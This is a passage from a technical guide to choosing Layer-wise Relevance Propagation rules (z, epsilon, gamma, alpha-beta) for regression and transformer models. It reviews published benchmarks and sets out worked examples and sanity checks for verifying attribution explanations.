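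A gamma of 0.001 is almost the same as the z-rule. For contributions of 3 and −2 and a relevance of 1, it gives 2.994 and −1.994, while the z-rule gives 3 and −2. A gamma of 130 gives 1.005 and −0.005, which is almost alpha-1-beta-0. Lee and Millan Arias's vision composite, modelled on AttnLRP, therefore strongly favours positive weights in the one convolutional layer that takes the pixels as input and stays close to the z-rule everywhere else. The standard composite for VGG-16 has the same order.

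Lee and Millan Arias tested this composite on a vision transformer by hiding patches of 1,000 images, once from the most to the least relevant and once in the opposite order. A better explanation gives a larger area between the two curves of the network's score. Their software, DynamicLRP, and the original AttnLRP both reached 1.46. Integrated Gradients reached 0.10, and Gradient × Input, at −0.003, was no better than a random order, at −0.023. Since a gamma of 0.001 changes so little, most of this improvement probably comes from the treatment of attention, normalisation and the first layer.

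The language tests used two models that answer questions by selecting a passage from a text. With a gamma of 0.001, the token with the most relevance was inside the model's chosen answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. Only the Flan-T5 test used the AttnLRP rules, so the results provide little basis for comparing ways of handling attention. The tests also included no comparison with the epsilon rule.

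Before using a larger gamma in a transformer, users should check whether their software implements the plain or the generalised gamma rule. The linear layers receive normalised activations, which are often negative, and GELU also produces some negative values. As in other networks, negative inputs can cause the plain gamma rule to favour opposing contributions or reverse signs. The generalised gamma rule avoids this, but for language models the epsilon rule with a small, correctly signed epsilon is simpler.

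## Choosing rules for a regression model

An LRP rule does the same arithmetic whether the network predicts a class or a temperature. If regression needs different rules, the reason must be the signs of its outputs, the networks people use for it, or what people want to learn from the explanation. The common advice is that the epsilon rule is safer for regression because a continuous output is often a balance of opposing effects, and the explanation has to preserve their signs and sizes.

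### The case for epsilon

Higgs and colleagues make this case for weather and climate, where many quantities depend on competing tendencies such as forcing and dissipation. One of the three equations of their Lorenz-63 system shows such a balance:

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x, y and z are the three state variables, so z isn't a pre-activation. If x is 8, y is 9 and z is 24, the first term is 72 and the second is −64, so z rises at a rate of 8. Suppose a network predicts this rate with a linear output neuron that has two contributions, 72 and −64:

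| Rule at the output neuron | Relevance of the rising tendency | Relevance of the falling tendency |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 72 | −64 |
| Epsilon of 0.1 | 71.1 | −63.2 |
| Gamma of 0.25 | 27.7 | −19.7 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 8 | 0 |

The epsilon rule changes the result by about 1%. The gamma rule removes more than 60% of both effects, and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule completely hides the balance between them. Higgs and colleagues conclude that amplifying positive contributions can distort the signed balance of effects, but accept that such a rule may suit someone studying what drives an extreme event, such as a heatwave or heavy rain.

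The argument is sound for a linear output neuron, where the contributions fully match the effects of the inputs. But a user can keep the z-rule at that neuron and use gamma in the other layers, and the table is not evidence against that combination. It is still unclear which rule works best in the hidden layers, where a neuron's contributions don't always match the effects of the inputs.

### A climate benchmark with known attributions

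Mamalakis and colleagues built a regression task in which the true attributions are known. Each input is a map of sea surface temperature anomalies at 458 points. They drew a million maps at random, using correlations between points taken from real observations. Each point has its own piecewise linear function, which has five break points and is zero when the anomaly is zero. The output is the sum of the 458 function values. Since the points don't interact, the true attribution of each point, relative to a map of zeros, is the value of its function.

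A dense network with six hidden ReLU layers was trained on 900,000 maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output. Linear regression explained 65%, so the task needs a non-linear model.

For each test map, the correlation between the z-rule's relevances and the true attributions was about 0.8 on average. Gradient × Input, which is equivalent to the z-rule in this network, also averaged about 0.8, as did Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records the change in the output. The gradient alone averaged almost zero.

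The alpha-1-beta-0 rule necessarily gave every point the sign of the prediction. Mamalakis and colleagues allowed for this by comparing its attributions with the absolute values of the true attributions and reversing the sign for negative predictions, but it still scored systematically lower than the z-rule. On one map they show, it scored 0.58 and the z-rule scored 0.82.

On that map, the rule also gave positive relevance to the whole Atlantic, although the Atlantic had lowered the output. This is worse than leaving out the opposing effects. Across the test maps, the rule agreed better with the absolute values of the attributions than with the attributions after negative values were set to zero. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied it to a linear model, however, only the points that raised the output received relevance.

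The mixing can arise in a small network. One feature, with a value of 1, feeds two hidden neurons with weights of 1 and 2, whose output weights are 1 and −1. Its contributions through them are 1 and −2, so it lowers the output by 1. A second feature adds 3 through a third neuron, and the output is 2. The z-rule gives the features −1 and 3. Alpha-1-beta-0 drops the contribution of −2 and shares the output between the contributions of 1 and 3, so the features get 0.5 and 1.5. The first feature now appears to raise the output, because the rule kept its weaker, positive path and discarded the stronger, negative one. This can't happen in a linear model, which has a single path per feature.

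The average of 0.8 is harder to interpret because much of the remaining error probably lies in the network. If the network had learned the true function exactly, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero would both recover every attribution perfectly, but neither scored higher than the z-rule. Neighbouring sea temperatures are strongly correlated, so a network can rely on the wrong neighbour and still predict well. The benchmark can therefore identify a crude rule but may not distinguish between two good ones.

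Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every relevance on a map leaves its score unchanged. The benchmark therefore tests the pattern and signs of the relevances, but not whether their values are right in the units of the output. Mamalakis and colleagues tested neither epsilon nor gamma. A tiny epsilon would have matched the z-rule, but the results for alpha-1-beta-0 are weak evidence of how a small gamma would perform.

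### Effects that level off

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested the epsilon rule on simulated regression data. Each of the twelve features had a known, separate effect on the output. These effects were linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. For each feature, they correlated its relevance with its true effect across 1,000 test cases, and they repeated the procedure with 200 dense ReLU networks. This measure can detect a rule that shrinks relevance more in some predictions than in others, as a large epsilon does when the output is near zero. A correlation within one relevance map would miss this difference.

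The z and epsilon rules did almost as well as the best methods when effects were linear, but became much worse and less stable when effects were non-linear. The alpha-beta rule did poorly throughout and was close to guessing for non-linear effects. The test did not include the gamma rule. Standardising the inputs helped, which makes sense for rules that use zero as their reference point.

The networks learned the non-linear effects less well, explaining 91% of the variance for linear effects on standardised data but only 60% for discontinuous ones. That can't be the main reason for the drop, because Shapley-based methods and methods that used the average input as their reference still agreed closely with the truth on the same networks.

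A better reason is that the z-rule multiplies a feature by the local slope. For example, two hidden neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), an effect that rises with the feature x up to 1 and then stays level. At x = 3 the neurons output 3 and 2, so the effect is 1. The slope there is zero, so the z-rule gives the feature no relevance and assigns all of it to the second neuron's bias. An epsilon of 0.1 in the hidden layer barely changes this, but the gamma rule gives the feature some relevance. It reduces the negative bias's share in the second neuron, so that neuron subtracts less from the feature's relevance.

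The table also includes two cases in which a single hidden neuron receives contributions of 3 and −2 and passes its output on unchanged. Without a bias, the neuron would switch off if only the second input were present. A bias of 10 keeps it on whichever inputs are present, so the network is linear over the whole range. The output layer uses the z-rule throughout, and the Shapley values treat an absent feature as zero.

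| Rule in the hidden layer | Neuron can switch off | Neuron stays on | Effect levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 | 0 |
| Epsilon of 0.1 | 2.73 and −1.82 | 2.97 and −1.98 | 0.05 |
| Gamma of 0.25 | 2.14 and −1.14 | 2.89 and −1.54 | 0.27 |
| Gamma of 1 | 1.50 and −0.50 | 2.75 and −0.92 | 0.60 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 1 and 0 | 2.54 and 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 2 and −1 | 3 and −2 | 1 |

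If the neuron stays on, the objection to gamma is right, because the z-rule is exact and a gamma of 0.25 understates the opposing effect by almost a quarter. If the neuron can switch off, the z-rule distorts the balance, while a gamma of 0.25 comes close to the Shapley values. For the effect that levels off, even alpha-1-beta-0 works better than epsilon, provided the z-rule is first used to separate the two hidden neurons.

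The claim that gamma distorts a balance depends on the z-rule giving the correct balance, which it does only as far as the network is linear between zero and the actual input. This is consistent with the experience of Letzgus and colleagues, who used a gamma of 2.5 in the first layer of their regression networks and write that a larger gamma, especially in lower layers, brings explanations closer to Shapley values. They don't report a comparison of different gammas, so I would treat this as informed practice rather than a measured result.

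### What the Lorenz-63 study measures

For a physical system with known equations, a researcher can calculate a reference without using the network. Higgs and colleagues trained a dense network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 state 0.25 time units ahead, with an R² of 0.9999. They then used the equations to compute how each of the three forecast variables responds to a small change in each of the three starting variables. These nine derivatives are the physical counterpart of the network's gradient. Multiplying each derivative by the corresponding starting value gives a counterpart of Gradient × Input, and averaging the derivatives along a path from the mean state gives a counterpart of Integrated Gradients.

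They compared the methods at 500 states, which makes 4,500 signed values per method. The correlations with the network's own Gradient × Input were:

| LRP rule | With signs | Absolute values only |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gamma | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

This is only weak evidence for gamma, because Higgs and colleagues used it only in the penultimate layer, with an epsilon of 0.1 everywhere else, and they don't report the value of gamma. A small gamma in one layer would leave any explanation close to the epsilon version. The evidence against alpha-1-beta-0 is stronger, because that rule also replaced epsilon in just one layer and still changed the explanations a great deal.

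Agreement with Gradient × Input measures only how close a rule is to the z-rule, so it can't show how good the rule is. In the table of hidden neurons above, any gamma that corrected the z-rule's errors would have lowered this correlation. The physical reference for LRP has the same limitation, since it is Gradient × Input with the true derivatives in place of the learned ones. Higgs and colleagues state that each reference is a ground truth only for the family of methods it was built to match.

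Errors in the network complicate the comparison further. The explanations differed most from the physical references inside the two lobes, where the forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities. Between the lobes, errors grow fast, so the network had to learn the dynamics properly. An explanation may therefore match the physics poorly because it correctly shows the network's wrong sensitivities.

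Higgs and colleagues advise against rules such as alpha-1-beta-0 for outputs that can have either sign, and their evidence supports this. Their advice doesn't name gamma. There is still no theoretical basis for choosing rules in regression, and they would build one on the epsilon rule, whose justification they find clearer.

### Gamma against the z-rule on seven datasets

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* contains the closest thing to a fair test of gamma in regression, although the paper is about why a model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty as the variance of ten predictions, which come either from ten networks trained on the same data or from one network run ten times with a tenth of its neurons switched off at random. The method explains each prediction separately, then scores a feature by the variance of its relevance across the ten explanations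 or by the covariance between its relevance and the prediction.

In the paper, this was done with both Gradient × Input and the generalised gamma rule, with gamma set to 0.2 in every layer. All the networks were dense ReLU networks, where setting gamma to 0 gives Gradient × Input, so the two versions differ only in gamma.

To score them, the paper removed features from the most to the least relevant, filled in plausible values, and tracked how quickly the uncertainty fell. A smaller area under this curve is better. These are the averages over seven regression datasets, which include house prices, wine quality and electricity prices:

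| Source of the ten predictions | Feature score | Gamma of 0.2 | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks | Variance | 0.269 | 0.291 |
| Ten networks | Covariance | 0.284 | 0.343 |
| One network, random neurons off | Variance | 0.354 | 0.371 |
| One network, random neurons off | Covariance | 0.382 | 0.434 |

Gamma did better in 23 of the 28 individual comparisons, tied in three and did worse in two, both on bicycle rentals. Gamma also did better when both methods were applied directly to the variance, by 0.288 to 0.338 and by 0.398 to 0.432. That comparison is harder to interpret, because the methods also differ in how they treat the squaring of the deviations.

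This is evidence against the idea that gamma is unsafe for regression, but the score depends only on the order of the features, not on whether their relevances are correct in the target's units, such as euros or degrees. Gamma may also help more when explaining a variance than when explaining a prediction. It reduces gradient noise, which differs between networks and so adds directly to the variance of the relevances. The paper didn't include the epsilon rule. A tiny epsilon would have done no better than Gradient × Input, but one large enough to act as a filter might have.

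No published experiment seems to have applied the epsilon and gamma rules, each throughout the same regression network, and scored both against known attributions. Higgins and colleagues varied only the rule, keeping the network and test cases fixed, but they explained a class logit. The same design would work for a continuous output, with Shapley values as the reference attributions and several values each of epsilon and gamma.

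### Task or architecture?

Much of the evidence on regression comes from dense networks with few inputs, while the evidence for favouring positive contributions comes mostly from convolutional image classifiers. Mamalakis and colleagues' benchmarks differ in the same way. The z-rule averaged about 0.8 in their dense regression network but reached only 0.5 to 0.6 on the examples from their convolutional classifier of frames, where a composite with alpha-1-beta-0 in the lower layers did best. The z-rule may suit regression and composites may suit classification, but the difference could equally come from the convolutional layers, the max-pooling or the number of inputs, which was 458 in the regression benchmark and 4,225 in the classification benchmark.

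The way the rules work suggests that the choice between them should depend more on the network's architecture than on whether it does regression or classification. There is no obvious reason for a network that predicts temperature to have less gradient noise than a cat detector of the same design. Koenen and Wright call their restriction to regression negligible, because most attribution methods ignore a classifier's final activation and start from the value before it. They are right about the calculation, but they leave out the differences in units and reference value that Letzgus and colleagues stress, which affect what a user needs from the result. Testing the rules on a convolutional network trained on a regression task with known attributions would help to settle the question, and Mamalakis and colleagues suggest using their framework for such networks.

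Published applications already tend to follow the architecture. Higgs and colleagues review several of them:

- Hilburn and co-workers trained a convolutional network to produce synthetic radar images from satellite data and explained it with alpha-1-beta-0. Higgs and colleagues find this natural, because the output is never negative and the interest was in extreme values.
- Hoffman and co-workers forecast the velocity of Arctic sea ice, which can have either sign. They used alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers and epsilon elsewhere.
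- Tao and co-workers applied LRP to forecasts of daily streamflow, and found that a modified recurrent network gave rainfall more relevance than the standard version did.
- Kim and co-workers found that a few inputs held about 80% of the relevance in a model of fine-particle air pollution. A model retrained on those inputs was about as accurate.

Letzgus and colleagues' network for estimating age from faces had the same split as the sea ice model. So for convolutional regression networks, researchers have often chosen a rule that favours positive contributions more strongly than gamma does. Both positive and negative relevance can still reach the input, as in the composites for classifiers.

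None of these applications shows that its rules were the right ones. Several rules may produce relevance that matches a scientist's expectations. Retraining on the most relevant inputs is also a weak check, because correlated inputs can substitute for one another.

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* used the generalised gamma rule on convolutional networks that forecast German electricity prices, with a gamma of 0.3 in the convolutional layers and 0.1 in the dense ones. Standardised features are zero at their average and would then receive no relevance, so the paper replaced each value x before training with the four values 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, at least one of which is always nonzero. This gives the network four times as many inputs, and the all-zero input no longer corresponds to any real state.

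The z-rule works with activations and weights of any sign, while the plain gamma rule needs non-negative activations. Applied papers can misstate these conditions. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how much longer equipment will last, presents the z, epsilon and gamma rules but incorrectly reserves the z-rule for non-negative activations and weights.

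### Which rule to use

The case against using alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer of a regression network is strong. It follows from the algebra, and the climate benchmark and the simulations both confirm it. There is only weak evidence that epsilon is safer than gamma, mainly the argument about balance, which applies to linear neurons, and results for alpha-1-beta-0 that don't carry over to a small gamma. Gamma did better than the z-rule in the most direct test of the two.

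The epsilon rule still has practical advantages. With a tiny epsilon of the correct sign, it gives nearly the same result as the z-rule, needs no tuning, and handles negative inputs and outputs. For a shallow dense network whose effects are roughly linear, there is little reason to use anything else. A large epsilon doesn't have these advantages, and unlike gamma, it loses relevance. Letzgus and colleagues consider conservation of relevance crucial for an explanation in physical or monetary units.

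A sensible starting point for a deep or convolutional network is the z-rule at the output and in the upper layers, and the generalised gamma rule in the lower layers, with gamma between about 0.1 and 0.25. That range comes from common settings and small examples, not from a systematic search. The table gives starting points for particular cases. Several rows can apply to the same network, and the advice for the output neuron applies to every row.

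| Consideration | Case | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Output sign | Can be negative or near zero | z-rule at the output neuron, with no epsilon or gamma there |
| Output sign | Never negative | The same, since opposing effects can matter here too |
| Depth | A few dense layers, roughly linear effects | z-rule or a tiny, signed epsilon throughout |
| Depth | A few dense layers, effects that level off or switch | Compare the z-rule with a gamma of 0.1 to 0.25 in the hidden layers |
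| Architecture | Deep convolutional network | z-rule in the upper layers, gamma in the lower ones |
| Architecture | Transformer | Special rules for attention and normalisation; small epsilon in the linear layers, or generalised gamma if an image map is noisy |
| Architecture | Negative features or hidden values | Generalised gamma instead of plain gamma |
| Exact sums | Relevances must add up in the output's unit | z-rule or gamma, with the biases' share reported separately; no large epsilon |
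| Question | What raised and what lowered the prediction, and by how much? | z-rule or a small gamma; never alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer |
| Question | What drives extreme high values? | A large gamma or alpha-1-beta-0 in the lower layers is acceptable |
| Question | Why this value and not a nearby one? | Restructure the network for the reference value, then use gamma below the output layer |
| Question | What are the fair shares of up to 15 or 20 features? | Compute the Shapley values directly |

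## Checking an explanation before relying on it

An LRP explanation can look plausible and still come from faulty code, an unsuitable rule or the wrong reference. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation may match an expert's expectations without reflecting how the model reached its prediction. The checks below start with those that take the least work. The first three test the arithmetic, and any failure there needs fixing before the later checks are of much use.

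### Reproduce Gradient × Input

Set every layer to the z-rule, with no epsilon or gamma, and compute the relevances for a few dozen inputs. Then compute the gradient with the deep learning library and multiply it by the input. In a ReLU network the two results must agree for every feature, apart from rounding, because the methods are equivalent. The pattern of a mismatch usually points to its cause:

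| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All relevances in a prediction are off by the same factor | The backward pass started from a value other than the output |
| The mismatch disappears when all biases are zero | The denominator leaves out the bias |
| The mismatch begins below a max-pooling layer | The software spreads relevance over all the pooled neurons |
| The result is "not a number" | The software divides by zero at some neurons |

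The equivalence doesn't hold for networks with tanh, sigmoid or GELU activations, but users of these networks can still test the code on a small ReLU network with the same types of layer. The test network can have random weights, because the equivalence doesn't depend on training.

This check doesn't cover the settings it switches off. You can test those by running the two-input network without biases and comparing the results with the tables in the epsilon and gamma sections.

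### Account for the sum at every layer

The relevance that arrives at a layer should equal the relevance it passes down, plus the biases' share, plus whatever epsilon absorbs. This is the account for the variant of the two-input network with a bias of 1, an output of 4 and an epsilon of 0.1 in both layers:

| Layer | Arrives | Passes down | Biases | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output neuron | 4.000 | 3.902 | 0 | 0.098 |
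| Hidden layer | 3.902 | 0.929 | 2.787 | 0.186 |

The code passes if every row balances. If not, the first row that doesn't balance shows where the fault is. Two likely causes are an alpha-beta rule at neurons whose contributions are all positive, and an attention layer that assigns the full relevance to each of the two factors it multiplies. A row that balances can still reveal a problem. Here the biases account for 70% of the output, so the features account for little of it.

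A correct sum is weak evidence that the attributions are correct. Letzgus and colleagues point out that any method's attributions can be scaled to give the correct sum. The shifting method in their comparison gives the correct sum despite its large errors, and the plain gamma rule can reverse every sign at the output without changing the sum.

### Look at negative predictions

The next check is to explain a few dozen predictions with negative outputs, including some close to zero. For a classifier, these can be the logits of losing classes. Each neuron in the last hidden layer should have relevance of the same sign as its contribution to the output. If all the signs are reversed, the epsilon term probably isn't given the sign of the denominator, or the plain gamma rule is applied at the output neuron. Uniform signs may be correct in a single prediction, but if every feature's relevance has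 the same sign as the output in many predictions, the explanation probably uses alpha-1-beta-0 throughout the network, or a very large gamma.

A quick test can also check for all of these faults at the output neuron. Reversing the signs of that neuron's weights and bias makes the network predict the negative of its original output. When the same inputs are explained again, every relevance should change sign and keep its size. The z-rule, the signed epsilon rule and the generalised gamma rule pass. The unsigned epsilon rule, the plain gamma rule and alpha-1-beta-0 fail if the output neuron uses them.

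Negative activations can cause the same reversals in hidden layers, but these layers need a different test. For the epsilon and gamma rules, the software can count the neurons that have relevance to pass on and whose modified denominator has a different sign from their pre-activation. This count should be zero.

Relevance scores can pass all these tests by having the right signs, even if their sizes are wrong. This happens with a large epsilon at the output, which removes most of the relevance from predictions near zero.

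### Sweep epsilon and gamma

The user can then vary epsilon and gamma, one at a time, and record which features change sign or move in or out of the top few. Reasonable values are 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for epsilon, and 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for gamma. The epsilon section described a feature that receives 1 from a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.1 and −0.8 from one with a pre-activation of 2. A sweep gives:

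| Epsilon | Relevance of the feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.44 |

The sign changes at an epsilon of about 0.027. Someone who compared only 0.1 and 1 would conclude, wrongly, that the sign was stable.

A conclusion passes if it holds both when the user halves the chosen value of epsilon or gamma and when they double it. If it doesn't, the explanation is not enough to answer the question, and the user should either say so or turn to Shapley values. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports that LRP tends to concentrate relevance on very few features, that the rule and its parameters affect how many, and that they have to be tuned separately for each observation. Tuning for each prediction seems risky to me, since users can keep adjusting until they get the map they expected. Choosing the settings on other inputs first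 is safer.

Stability isn't evidence of correctness either. Alpha-1-beta-0 gives very stable maps, partly because it ignores much of the network.

### Remove features and measure the change

The usual perturbation test for classifiers, described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), ranks the features by relevance, replaces them one after another starting with the most relevant, and tracks the score. The score should fall faster than it does when the features are replaced in random order. A comparison with the order from Gradient × Input is also useful, because it shows whether a more elaborate rule ranks the features any better. If the explanation does no better than random, either the relevances are wrong or the replacement values are unsuitable.

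In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran a version of this test with three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 most relevant regions of each image with patches from a blurred copy, which removes texture but keeps the colours fairly natural. Several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

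Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, also located the regions that matter to the classifier. However, Sixt and colleagues found that its maps stay the same when the weights of a network's last layer are random. A method can therefore locate these regions without depending on the layer that chooses the class.

For regression, the test is whether the change in the output is consistent with the feature's relevance in direction and size, rather than whether the score falls. If a feature has negative relevance, replacing its value should raise the output. Compared with the average flat, the first flat from the introduction had a relevance of −30,000 euros for floor area. Giving it the average floor area should therefore raise the predicted price by 30,000 euros, and it does, because that model is linear.

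In a non-linear network, the change depends on which other features are present. For the two-input network without biases, with absent features set to zero:

| Change in the output | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the feature when the other is absent | +5 | −1 |
| Adding the feature when the other is present | +2 | −4 |
| Average, which is the Shapley value | +3.5 | −2.5 |

Removing one feature at a time measures only the second row, so the z-rule's −4 for x_2 looks more accurate than its 5 for x_1, although both miss the Shapley values by 1.5. A fairer test uses random groups of features, as in the Inception V3 experiment described earlier. When the change in the output is plotted against the sum of each group's relevances, the points should lie near a line with a slope of 1. A slope well below 1 means that the relevances are too large, and scattered points suggest noise or strong interactions.

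Correlated features make all of these tests less reliable. Suppose a network predicts rainfall from a map of sea temperatures, and a whole region is 3 degrees warmer than usual. Setting one grid point to its average creates a cold spot one cell wide, which doesn't occur in real oceans. The network never saw such a map in training, so its response may be unrelated to how it uses real maps. Higgs and colleagues suggest perturbing physically coherent groups of variables together, such as all the grid cells in a weather front. Taking the replacement values from a similar real case also helps.

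Retraining the network without the removed features also avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different network. The test may also not distinguish well between explanation methods. Sixt and colleagues cite results where both Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking on such a test.

### Randomise the upper layers

An explanation should change when the weights near the output change, because the prediction changes too. Sixt and colleagues checked this on 200 ImageNet images with a test that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018. They used two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper residual network. They replaced the weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and moving towards the input, and compared the maps before and after with SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

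Even when some convolutional layers were random, SSIM stayed close to 1 for one group of methods, which included alpha-1-beta-0, while the maps changed for a second group, which included the z-rule and DeepLIFT. The methods split the same way when the network was intact and a random class was explained instead of the correct one, with SSIM very close to 1 for the first group and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second.

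They also measured how each rule loses information as it propagates relevance towards the input. They placed two random sets of relevances at an upper layer, propagated both down, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if the results differ only in scale. Every modified rule they tested except the z-rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, though the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. In a network of only six layers, the median similarity for the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 was above 0.999999.

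The reason is that each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix of fractions. Under alpha-1-beta-0 these fractions are never negative, so every step mixes the relevances by a kind of averaging. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix has the form c γᵀ, where c and γ are vectors (this γ has nothing to do with the gamma rule). Multiplying it by any relevance vector v gives

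(c γᵀ) v = (γᵀ v) · c

The bracketed term on the right is a single number, so the upper layers can change the map's scale and overall sign, but its pattern is always c.

The two-input network shows how this depends on the rule. Imagine a stack of layers that all share relevance as its hidden layer does, and start once with a relevance of 1 at the first neuron and once with 1 at the second. Each layer multiplies the gap between the two explanations by the difference between the fractions that the two neurons send to x_1:

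| Rule | First neuron's fraction | Second neuron's fraction | Gap after one layer | Gap after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 58 |
| Gamma of 0.25 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.7 |
| Gamma of 1 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

In this example, a small gamma preserves the difference and a gamma of 1 slowly erases it. Real layers have many more neurons, and negative fractions don't guarantee that a rule preserves the difference. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has negative fractions but still converged in the experiments. Sixt and colleagues report no results for the gamma rule in their main experiments, so anyone using a large gamma in many layers should measure the cosine similarity for their own network.

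Composites only partly pass the weight-randomization test. When VGG-16 was explained with the z-rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule below them, randomizing the weights changed the maps. But Sixt and colleagues found that the upper layers could only strengthen or weaken coarse regions of the map, without changing the details inside them. In ResNet-50, the composite didn't fix the maps' insensitivity to the weights.

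Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, accept that explanations should respond to the weights. Their objection is to ranking methods by how much the maps change. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps A and B within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so their SSIM is close to zero, the best possible score. The test therefore rewards noisy methods such as Gradient × Input.

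Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. By their formula, if one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. They tested this on VGG-16 with the z-rule in the dense layers and a gamma that fell from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers. After they randomised everything above layer 12, faces and the outline of a fish still stood out, while a lake and grass stayed irrelevant.

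These are good reasons not to expect a completely new map, but they don't explain why the map barely changes when the weights are intact and the user asks about another class. Sixt and Landgraf made the same point about a study by Arras and colleagues, in which alpha-1-beta-0 was good at finding the object that a question about an image referred to. They trained a similar network, with 93% accuracy, and compared 1,000 explanations. Asking a different question changed the map, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question produced a map that looked the same. The question enters this network below its final layers, so the map can change with the question without reflecting how the network chooses its answer.

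*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as showing the input information that a decision used, instead of as scores for the inputs. Some heatmaps may still be useful when read this way, but this doesn't help someone who needs relevance values in degrees or euros.

When testing an explanation by randomizing the network's weights, it is best to use signed maps and treat the result as pass or fail, as Binder and colleagues advise. Users of a classifier should also explain a second class. For a network with one continuous output, the cosine similarity test is more convenient because it doesn't change the weights. If randomization hardly changes the map, the rule ignores the upper layers. A large change doesn't show that the map is right, since it may just be noisy.

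### Compare with a slower method on a small case

The last check compares LRP with exact Shapley values. If there are too many features to compute these exactly, the user can group the features and sum the relevances in each group. With twelve groups, exact Shapley values need only 4,096 network evaluations per prediction. Both methods must use the same reference, so absent features should take the value that LRP treats as zero.

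The comparison should include sizes. For the two-input network without biases, the Shapley values are 3.5 and −2.5:

| Rule in both layers | Relevances | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 5 and −4 | 2.25 |
| Epsilon of 0.1 | 4.09 and −3.35 | 0.53 |
| Gamma of 0.25 | 3 and −2 | 0.25 |
| Gamma of 1 | 1.75 and −0.75 | 3.06 |

All four rules get the signs and the order right and differ only in their error. Higgs and colleagues found something similar in their Lorenz-63 tests. When they scored attribution methods against a reference built for a different family of methods, the signs still agreed in 65% to 76% of cases, but the correlation between the sizes dropped to 0.19–0.33. They left the smallest quarter of the reference values out of the sign comparison because noise determines the sign of such small values.

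For large inputs, Integrated Gradients takes less computation than Shapley values as a standard of comparison, but it can be a poor test of the z-rule. In a ReLU network without biases, moving from the input straight towards zero shrinks every pre-activation in proportion. No neuron switches on or off, so the gradient stays constant, and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives exactly the same values as the z-rule, 5 and −4. This agreement is therefore no evidence that the z-rule's explanation is right, and a gamma that came closer to the Shapley values would look worse on this test.

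Shapley values are also limited, because they involve the same unrealistic combinations of features as the perturbation test. A gamma that suits a small network may not suit a deep one. A large disagreement with Shapley values is a reason to investigate, starting with whether the two methods use different references.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and propose a checklist so that studies state them. For LRP, the name of a rule is not enough, because authors use the same names for different formulas. The table shows what a reader needs in order to repeat and interpret an explanation, with an invented network that predicts flat prices as the example:

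| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Start value | Predicted price of 150 thousand euros, converted back from standardised targets |
| Reference | Zero input, which represents the average flat in the training data |
| Rule for each layer | z-rule at the output, generalised gamma rule in both hidden layers |
| Parameters | Gamma of 0.25, no epsilon |
| Bias handling | Kept in every denominator, with their shares reported separately |
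| Unattributed share | Features −45, output bias +200, hidden biases −5 |

When the hidden layers use the gamma rule, the zero input only partly specifies the reference, so readers also need the exact rule and its parameters. If the study includes a perturbation test or Shapley values, it should report the replacement values for absent features and whether it changed correlated features together.
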